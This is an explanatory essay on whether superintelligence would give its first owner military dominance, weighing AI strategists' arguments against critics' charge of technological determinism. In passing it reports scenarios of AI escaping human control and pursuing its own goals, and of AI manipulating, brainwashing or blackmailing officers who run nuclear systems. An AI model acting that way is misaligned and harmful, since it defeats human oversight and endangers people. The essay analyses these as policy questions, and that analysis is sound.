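# Technological determinism and the claim that AGI would bring military dominance

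## What technological determinism means and what the dispute is about

Some AI strategists hold that the first state to build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive task, could dominate all other states, including nuclear powers. Critics, many of them scholars of war and nuclear strategy, reply that this argument infers a political outcome from a technology alone. They say it overlooks that rivals adapt, that armed forces are slow to absorb new technology, and that political will determines what a war achieves.

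The critics' charge is technological determinism, the view that technology fixes social, political or military outcomes and that human choice and institutions play little part. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and in war, uses the term in its introduction and notes there that the papers do not accept this view.

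"AI strategists" believe that advanced AI could give its first possessor decisive power over rivals, but they disagree about what to do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they want to deter any state from trying to gain that position. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the US Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the AI race.

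Most critics accept that AI would matter in war. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is typical in expecting real military advantages for a country that develops human-level AI, but thinks them uncertain in kind and easy to overstate. A few critics also reject the premise that such a system is coming. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of it appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. The charge of determinism does not depend on this forecast, because the inference from capability to dominance could be sound or unsound whether or not the capability ever arrives.

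### Versions of technological determinism

The economist Robert Heilbroner posed the best-known question about technological determinism in the title of his 1967 paper, *Do Machines Make History?* He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. He took the remark to claim both that technology develops in a fixed order and that a given technology imposes certain social relations on the society that uses it.

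Heilbroner thought it plausible that technology develops in a fixed order, at least in production. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small, and that scientists can predict in broad terms what will become possible decades ahead. He argued that the order arises because people in any period are limited by what they know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria devised a steam engine in antiquity, but industry could not build steam engines cheaply and in quantity until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy. Even then, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder.

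Heilbroner was more guarded about technology's effect on social relations. A factory needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union ran factories much like capitalist ones under a different political order, so Heilbroner suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Heilbroner expected the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but declined to say whether they would work under capitalists or commissars. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from William James. In this view, technology is a mediating factor that society acts on and that acts on society in turn.

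Neither side in the AI dispute can simply adopt Heilbroner's verdict, because he expressly set aside the technology of war. He also tied the force of determinism to a period when market societies had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of controlling it. His distinction still applies, though. A technology may determine what an organization has to do to use it without determining who ends up in charge.

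By 1990 the term "technological determinism" covered several claims, and the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three. The normative claim is that technology dominates a society because its people have let efficiency and productivity displace their other standards of judgment. The nomological claim is that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology permit only one course of events, whatever anyone wants. The unintended consequences claim is that technologies have effects nobody planned. Bimber thought only the nomological claim should be called determinism. The normative claim puts the cause in people's values, and unplanned effects show that people lack control but not that technology fixed the result.

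His distinctions help to sort claims about AI. If states race because their leaders value supremacy over safety, that is determinism only in the normative sense. A war that starts because two governments misjudge each other's AI programmes is an unintended consequence. The claim that whoever first has superintelligence will prevail no matter what rivals do comes close to the nomological sense, and it is the one the critics dispute.

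In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed that "technological determinism" is mostly a critic's term, used to dismiss a claim, and that the people it is aimed at seldom apply it to themselves. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses US senator Bernie Sanders's 2025 video on AI and the working class in relation to technological determinism, and notes that Sanders never uses the phrase. Dafoe proposed a more useful typology, in which a claim is more determinist the more weight it gives to technology's tendencies to develop on its own and to shape society. He added that determinist and anti-determinist accounts can both be right at different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years will see people making choices, while one who compares continents over five centuries may see societies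 converge on the same tools, partly because societies without them are at a disadvantage in military and economic competition.

Dafoe later directed the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and then joined Google DeepMind, so people on both sides of the dispute are familiar with the concept.

The most important distinction for claims about AI and war is between strong and weak forms of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology fixes the outcome, so a state that builds superintelligence first will dominate whatever rival governments, its own generals or its voters do. In the weak form, technology shifts the odds under stated conditions. Being first makes dominance more likely, by an amount that depends on factors such as the length of the lead and the kind of weapons rivals already hold. One realistic way for a rival to avoid being dominated would refute the strong form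 but not the weak one, which has to be tested by estimating how much the odds shift and how often the conditions hold.

Writers sometimes describe the military advantage from superintelligence as likely and sometimes as certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the chapter "II. From AGI to Superintelligence" of *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "would likely provide a decisive military advantage", while the chapter summary on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's site (2024) uses "will give".

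### The terms of the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Lindsay complains that usage is "all over the map", ranging from human-level performance in economically useful work to a new form of life. In Kreps and colleagues, the editors found that the contributors' definitions share the idea of a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person could, with some autonomy.

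Superintelligence lies well beyond that level. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to the same collection, calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, since nobody can describe in advance what such a system would think of. He suggests asking instead what it could not do. For example, it could not send a signal faster than light or predict the result of a coin that a general tosses in private. The lack of a clear definition affects the whole dispute, because a reader who is free to imagine any ability for the machine can always imagine one that would let it win.

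Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability. The idea is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. He uses "crossover" for the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The speed of takeoff matters for war because it determines how long rivals have to notice and respond, and it affects how far ahead the leader's weapons might get. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI that can stand in for human researchers could compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

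A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Bostrom coined the phrase, and *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes his definition as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The same essay points out that people who want their own country to win the AI race tend to use milder language. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority". Military superiority is a weaker condition, since a country can be much stronger than every rival and still be unable to dictate to them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much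 more than the power to destroy.

People disagree even about a historical case with a known weapon. In the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, another post in the reading group, one reader proposed that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a claim of the weak kind, conditional on the speed of takeoff. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

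Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. States protect it by making some of their weapons hard to find or hit, for instance by putting missiles on submarines and trucks, keeping bombers in the air, or storing warheads deep underground. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

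Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons matter less because of the size of the explosion than because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a minuscule economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear force makes it quite secure against invasion. He argues that to overcome such a deterrent, the owner of an AGI would need either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. Dominance over *every* rival would therefore require one of the two, or some way of making a nuclear-armed government give in without a fight.

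The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" in *On War* for whatever separates real war from war on paper, such as late orders, tired soldiers, bad weather and broken equipment. Each difficulty is small, but together they slow or spoil plans that look simple. Organizational friction extends the idea to peacetime, where it means the delays, errors and internal conflicts that make it hard to turn an idea into a working military force.

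### From capability to outcome

The claim that AI brings dominance combines five steps into one: an AI capability, a new weapon or plan, a fielded force, a military victory and a political result. Fearon's chapter suggests an example in which an AI system works out how to make drone swarms fight together extremely well, and the state that owns it wants a province from its neighbour.

| Link | In the example | Objection to reaching this link |
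|---|---|---|
| AI capability | The system can solve the problem of coordinating thousands of drones | None: the dispute takes it as given |
| New weapon or plan | Engineers have a design for the swarm and tactics for its use | Usually none |
| Fielded force | Factories have built the drones, and trained units can supply and operate them | Organizational friction |
| Military victory | The swarm defeats the neighbour's army | Adversary adaptation |
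| Political result | The neighbour gives up the province, and its inhabitants submit | Political will |

Friction is an objection to the step from design to force. As Fearon describes it, a brilliant idea for a swarm must still pass through factories and production processes, then thousands of further decisions, before an army can use it. The people making those decisions have different goals and withhold some of what they know. Friction in Clausewitz's original sense arises once fighting starts, so the objection also applies to the next step.

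Adversary adaptation, meaning whatever a threatened state does to blunt a rival's new capability, can stop military force from leading to victory. Weisiger cites Ukraine, where both armies have countered drones with electronic jamming and simple netting. Adaptation can also begin before the battle. A neighbour that learns of the drone swarm while it is still being designed can disperse its forces, copy the drones or sabotage the factory. If it has nuclear weapons, it can threaten to use them whether or not its army would lose.

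The objection from political will is that an attacker can win the war and still not get the political result it wanted. The neighbour's people may go on resisting under occupation, or the attacker's own public may decide that the province is not worth what it takes to hold it. Weisiger's example is Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

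The strong form of determinism requires every step in this chain to be nearly certain, while the weak form is compatible with much lower probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded. The capability then leads to the political result with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If each step has a 99 percent chance, the probability rises to about 96 percent.

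Multiplying the probabilities does not in itself support either side, because the result depends on the figures used, so a critic cannot show that the claim is false just by counting steps. The steps are also connected. An AI system able to design the swarm might also help to run the factories, predict the neighbour's countermeasures and draft the terms of surrender, in which case one capability would make each later step more likely. AI strategists tend to think it would, while critics tend to think that the later steps depend on things intelligence does not supply, such as time, materials and the consent of other people.

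## The case that superintelligence would decide military contests

AI strategists think of superintelligence as a workforce more than as a weapon. It would supply a vast number of very able researchers, engineers and planners who could work on whatever their owner needed next, so strategists expect this one capability to make all the later steps easier. They argue that companies will automate AI research and that the automated researchers will soon produce superintelligence. A government would then apply it to military research and make decades of progress in a few years or even months, giving its forces weapons that rivals could neither match nor resist.

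### Automating AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Aschenbrenner, who quotes Good in Situational Awareness, thinks a machine would only need to be able to do an AI researcher's job. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks up ideas, runs experiments on a computer and interprets the results, none of which requires a laboratory or a robot.

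He estimates the size of the automated workforce from the number of AI chips. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought either an hour's use of one chip or about 33,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a leading model. Thirty million chips, a number within the range he expected by 2027, could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of more than 100 million people.

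Leading laboratories had a few hundred researchers when Aschenbrenner wrote, so automated researchers would increase research effort about a millionfold. He expects progress to speed up only tenfold, because they would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck. He argues that they would use that computing power better by testing ideas at small scale, removing bugs before a run and predicting many results without running anything. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of improvements in AI algorithms into a year. He estimates that this would bring a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, comparable to the jump from GPT-2, which he likens to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he likens to a smart high-school student.

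Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures. Aschenbrenner accepts this and treats the size of the effect as an empirical question. He estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If that pattern held, a hundredfold gain would let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and it would need only ten times as many to achieve the next hundredfold gain, so the process would sustain itself. He calls these figures "napkin math", and they come from a short period at a few companies. If returns fell faster, he would still expect a large one-time jump. He considers an overnight explosion implausible and expects the move from automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, though possibly a few months or a few years.

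Hendrycks and colleagues state this step more conditionally. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, and note that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year. They expect an intelligence explosion only if the improvement cycles are fast enough and do not soon level off.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, gives dates for the step to superintelligence. In it, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI system that codes better than any person by March 2027. By June its algorithms are improving at ten times the normal rate, but overall progress is only about five times faster because the supply of chips grows no faster than before. The company has a superintelligence by December. The forecasters have since moved their dates later. According to *AI 2027's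 author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum summary, the lead author's median estimate for full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028. Such delays don't undermine the military argument, which depends on how fast AI improves once the process begins, not on the year it begins.

Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. But programming is only part of research, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that if AI automates 70 percent of a job, the other 30 percent soon becomes the bottleneck.

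In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the balance of power depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other has started, and it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage. He leaves the outcome open for speeds in between. Bostrom therefore claims only that the first superintelligence would probably dominate if takeoff were short compared with the gap between competitors.

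### From faster research to better weapons

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner extends the argument from AI research to military research. He asks the reader to imagine the military technology of the twentieth century arriving in less than a decade. An army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles in another couple, and to stealth aircraft and precision weapons in a couple more. An army still relying on horses and trenches would face an opponent with all of these weapons.

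He also has to explain how designs would become weapons in large numbers. He argues that getting robots to work well is mainly a software problem, and that automated researchers are good at software. Robots would then build factories, which would build more robots, until the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He accepts that robotics might add a few years, because physical tests and the first round of production take time. This answers the objection from organizational friction, because robots would replace many of the people and institutions that cause it, but the answer holds only once the robots exist.

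In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the governments waive most regulations. Existing factories switch to making robots, much as car plants switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 argues that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in that time. The comparison is loose, since a car factory does not produce the machine tools, chips and power stations it depends on.

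Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", not merely as a new weapon. This claim is what most distinguishes the argument from older predictions about wonder weapons. A state that falls behind in one kind of weapon can usually compensate with another. Aschenbrenner agrees, and says the United States could lose its lead in hypersonic missiles or stealth without the military balance turning against it. But a rival with superintelligence would be ahead in every field at once, and would pull further ahead while others worked on countermeasures to its last invention. The past failure of a particular wonder weapon is therefore weaker evidence against this claim about superintelligence than against a claim about drones or missile defence.

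Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for the claim is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive. He also cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. In his chapter on the intelligence explosion, he compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, a comparison that illustrates how a second step can matter more than the first. The Hiroshima bomb did about as much damage as a raid by hundreds of conventional bombers, and seven years later the hydrogen bomb multiplied the explosive yield a thousandfold. But the hydrogen bomb is an awkward precedent for dominance, because the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear weapon within a few years and neither side could then disarm the other.

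### Getting past a nuclear deterrent

AI strategists have suggested ways to carry out a disarming strike, build a near-perfect defence and make a nuclear-armed government give in without a fight.

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must find its rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors and analysis could locate mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines now in service. He also suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory to find and sabotage its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise mention a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and a "fog of war machine" that would confuse a rival with elaborate deceptions.

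Aschenbrenner's case for defence rests on better interceptors and on robot factories that could produce thousands of them for each incoming missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but it would let through about three nuclear explosions if the missiles carried nuclear ones. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States tried to build a missile shield during the Cold War, under the Strategic Defense Initiative, and found that a defence without gaps was not feasible.

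A surprise attack and missile defences would work better together than either would alone. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, the attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, and the defences have the same chance of stopping each survivor. On average, half a warhead gets through, and the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent if the failures are independent. If both systems are 99 percent reliable, that chance drops to about 2 percent. Disarming a nuclear state by force would thus depend on extremely reliable systems that nobody could fully test beforehand. Aschenbrenner sets a high standard by predicting that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

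In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that a state might take over others without a fight, using only AI surveillance and propaganda, so that there would never be a clear moment when a nuclear response was appropriate. He also lists more direct ways around a nuclear deterrent: detecting and striking submarines, influencing the people who operate nuclear weapons, and hacking the satellites that detect launches.

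Amodei writes that he is not "totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold against what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He grants that the methods he lists may not be feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on their failing. This is a sound reason for precaution if the danger has even a modest probability, but it gives no reason to think the deterrent would fail.

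Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of superiority that other writers often treat as one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries by means such as a crippling cyberweapon or new drones while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate. They present both as possibilities and do not name any weapon they are confident AI would deliver.

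Aschenbrenner is more confident. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he treats a decisive military advantage as certain and says it would likely extend to destroying a nuclear deterrent in advance. Two sentences after listing methods, he drops the qualification and writes that it "would simply be no contest". The only support he adds in between is a mention of future scientific discoveries, such as a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons from a distance.

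### How long a lead would be enough

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq, and that a couple of years would mean complete dominance. His argument for shorter leads requires more assumptions. He finds it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves explosively, because those months might be the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman systems. Even before wide deployment, he adds, the first superintelligences might "perhaps" be enough, for instance by shutting down older militaries through hacking or by threatening every opposing leader with small drones, and the side that is ahead could then skip most of the industrial build-up.

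The six-month figure comes from AI 2027, which raises it in a "what if" question and never answers it. In the chapter for August 2027, American defence officials in the story wonder whether AI might be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". China is two months behind at that point and three months behind by November. The summary of the scenario's lessons states more firmly that the leading country will "by default" gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

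That default never leads to a military victory in the story. In the ending where the race continues, both countries arm themselves with superhuman AI and then agree to stop. In the other ending, the United States makes a favourable deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. Its lead of a few months gives it bargaining power but falls well short of leaving its opponent blind. A separate story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, describes a lag of just over six months as "a lifetime in the AI world", but a gap that large in AI progress need not produce an equally large gap in submarines or missiles.

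Amodei's main concern is whether a lead would last. In early 2025 he argued for keeping advanced chips from China because "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", since AI systems can help make smarter AI systems (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). He called this "at least the possibility", said it was unclear whether a world with a single leader would last, and wrote that the United States and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead. His 2026 essay repeats this argument and warns of the risk of a "runaway advantage". He makes a stronger claim about a nation whose military controls the whole "country of geniuses" while others have nothing equivalent. He writes that it is "hard to see" how the others could defend themselves, and likens the contest to a war between humans and mice.

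According to ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, Amodei also argued in the 2025 essay that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. He thought this, together with its industrial base, could help China take a commanding lead. If so, a rival's industrial base and military focus might offset a moderate lead in AI. Amodei's position is consistent if he believes that a large enough lead in AI outweighs these advantages, but he does not say how large.

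### What the argument takes for granted

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage, its military capability would have to grow extremely rapidly or discontinuously. If it grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. They could also foresee the danger and use force or threats to stop the project. A single state that developed superintelligence gradually and without interference might still gain a decisive advantage, but Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely.

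By their definition, superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it also undermines existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. This is why they write about superintelligence rather than AGI. A state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, which could happen slowly enough for others to keep up.

For the argument that the United States should race, Katzke and Futerman add two assumptions about governments: that they act rationally to secure their own survival, and that they know what superintelligence could do. They say they assume all these conditions without arguing for them. They aim to show that racing would be dangerous even if its advocates were right about the military stakes, so their paper is not independent support for the claim of dominance. They cite Aschenbrenner for the condition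 about nuclear retaliation.

Besides speed and the defeat of deterrence, dominance requires the state to control its superintelligence, because otherwise the state will not be the one that dominates. The state must also keep rivals from stealing or disabling the system.

| Source | Control of the system | Secrecy and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Unsolved and very difficult; a lead of about two years would give time to work on it | Security is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model |
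| Hendrycks and colleagues | Loss of control is "highly likely" in an all-out attempt at automated AI research | Satellites could easily observe a large project, and rivals could attack it |
| AI 2027 | Humans lose control in one ending; a small committee keeps it in the other | China steals an advanced American model early in 2027 |
| Amodei | The war with mice presupposes that one country's military controls the AI | He would hold rivals back by denying them chips |
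| Katzke and Futerman | They take no position on how likely loss of control is | Secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required |

Most of these writers doubt that the requirements would be met without great effort, so their statements about dominance are better read as conditional. A state could overpower the others if it gets superintelligence first, keeps control of it and protects it. Short quotations tend to leave out these conditions. The conditions also conflict with each other. Katzke and Futerman point out that the rapid leap needed for a decisive advantage is also where, in theory, the risk of losing control is highest. A government that slowed down to keep control would lose some of the lead its advantage depends on, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to allow for slowing down.

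### What AI strategists say about adaptation, institutions and will

Some AI strategists expect rivals to respond before superintelligence arrives. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort once the Communist Party understands the stakes. He argues that China could build power stations for its datacenters faster than the United States, because it has added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole American system contains. He also expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's AI datacenters before it gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the expectation that threatened states would sabotage any bid for monopoly.

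They are much briefer about what a state could do after falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", but says little about how a nuclear power might use those years, for example by building more submarines, adding decoys or preparing to launch on warning. AI 2027 describes an arms race in which bird-sized drones hunt insect-sized ones and new missiles evade new interceptors, but both sides have superhuman AI. Amodei addresses the question directly. He accepts that drones can counter drones and that cyberdefence can improve, but only for a country with comparably powerful AI, so the outcome would still depend on who leads in AI. He assumes, without separate argument, that a defender cannot make up for weaker AI with simpler means, such as hiding or dispersing its weapons.

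Institutions get less space. Aschenbrenner mentions "the many frictions that could slow things down", but says in the next sentence that no godlike advances are necessary. Elsewhere he suggests that competition might force governments to remove rules that slow military production. Hendrycks and colleagues take the problem more seriously. They note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of tanks in the Second. They add that even if a superintelligence supplied the plans for a comprehensive missile defence, the speed of construction might still depend on the country's existing industry. This weakens any claim based on a lead of a few months, because a rival would have time to react during construction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the changes would come on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed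 for", and those institutions include the leading country's own ministries and general staff.

An OpenAI paper gives adaptation more prominence. In *AI and International Security*, which is based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power. They examine its effects on deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and states' ability to understand and adapt to a changing strategic environment. The subtitle includes "Key Uncertainties", and the framing leaves room for AI to help a threatened state adapt as well as to help an attacker.

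Arguments that superintelligence would decide military contests mostly mention political will only in passing, as a condition. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, compares the AI race to a race for nuclear weapons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that if America has nuclear weapons "and is willing to use them" and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. The United States had such a monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* and suggests that people with a decisive advantage may not use it because they dislike risk, cannot agree among themselves or consider the drawbacks too great. He thinks these concerns would restrain an AI pursuing its own goals less. If a state controlled its AI, however, people would still decide whether to use the advantage.

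Forecasts about those people may be the least reliable part of the case. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner's prediction about the end of the race is also milder than his language about complete dominance suggests. He expects the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer it a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option.

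## The critics' case and whether "determinism" is a fair name for the error

The critics reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Alex Weisiger assumes for the sake of argument that a country builds AGI, but doubts that the country would then win wars easily. James Fearon goes further and grants superintelligence, but argues that nuclear weapons would still protect the countries that have them. Jon Lindsay thinks nobody is about to build AGI or superintelligence. All three wrote for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, in autumn 2025, so they are not three independent sources.

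### Weisiger on the limits of genius and speed

Weisiger considers two advantages that AGI might have over human commanders: better decisions and faster ones. He argues that better decisions would help less than one might expect because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Choosing at random among several plans, known in game theory as a mixed strategy, leaves no pattern for even a perfect intelligence to exploit. His example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, when the Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would fall. If the Allied generals had realised this sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI might have identified the German plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

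Random choice protects a defender from an opponent who guesses better, but gives little protection from one with much better weapons, which are what AI strategists mostly expect from superintelligence. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one of them. If an attack succeeds only where nobody is on guard and both sides choose at random, the attacker wins half the time, however clever its generals are. If the attacker has weapons that win 90 percent of the time even against a guarded position, it wins 95 percent of the time overall.

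In discussing speed, Weisiger accepts that fast drone swarms or near-total surveillance might overcome the defences that make offensives so difficult today. But he argues that opponents would find countermeasures, and that equipment would not survive long under modern firepower, so an army with AGI could fight only as fast as it could replace its losses. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit, so on this point they disagree more about production than intelligence.

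Weisiger also questions the comparison behind many predictions. An army with AGI would easily defeat a backward opponent, but the advantage that matters is what AGI adds beyond the advanced weapons and ordinary AI that a serious rival would have. Ordinary AI could provide many of the benefits of speed before anyone had AGI.

He thinks cyberwarfare is where AGI is most likely to outperform people, but that this would fall far short of leaving an enemy defenceless. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but did not disable Ukrainian society. He adds that an AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, which keeps a critical system disconnected from outside networks. Air gaps can still be crossed, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection.

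Weisiger makes a stronger claim about nuclear weapons. He finds it "almost impossible to envision" rational leaders attempting a disarming strike in a world where nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. AI strategists predict that superintelligence would reverse those conditions, so Weisiger assumes part of what he needs to show.

### Fearon on superintelligence and nuclear weapons

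Fearon supplies much of the missing argument. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" for everything from present-day AI to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary claims about all of it. He concludes that none of it would greatly improve a state's ability to take much territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. His main reasons are that a threatened state has many ways to keep some of its weapons usable, and that nobody could test a disarming strike or reliably estimate its chances of success beforehand. His reasoning would hold even if Weisiger were wrong about the battlefield, since a nuclear-armed state that has lost its army can still destroy its attacker's cities.

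Fearon objects to a style of argument he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. Whatever defence a critic proposes, someone can imagine a new AI ability that defeats it. If a state disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, perhaps the AI can brainwash or blackmail the officers who run the system. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems if an AI could do this.

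He argues that people who assume AGI could do anything physics permits have no reason to race for it. Nobody could trust even their own government with such powers, so the rational course would be to destroy all work on the technology everywhere, by force if necessary. This is an effective reply to advocates of racing, but less effective against Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who already want to stop any state from gaining a monopoly.

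Fearon's conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. He accepts that early users of AGI might seize land from non-nuclear states, or marginal territory from nuclear ones, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. If he is right, no state could dominate *every* rival, but the leader in AI might still overpower many countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several states had it, but this would help those countries only if they had it too.

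Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, two of the collection's editors, had earlier listed five hard security problems that AGI might pose. Of these, Fearon considers sudden wonder weapons and a shift in the global balance of power too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or preemptive attacks. He worries more that AGI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting for themselves, so his argument covers only what a government could achieve with AI that it controls.

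Weisiger and Fearon mostly discuss wars between major powers. Most wars are limited, meaning that a state commits only part of its resources to a specific aim. In these wars, the side with better technology often fails. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and left in 2021, although its economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's. It might have won an unrestricted war, but it was unwilling to accept the human and political consequences. AI could weaken this objection by reducing the losses and spending that war requires. The objection also hardly applies to total war, in which each side uses everything it has and a technological lead matters most.

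### Lindsay's rejection of AGI

Lindsay compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. He calls much of that talk bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without concern for the truth.

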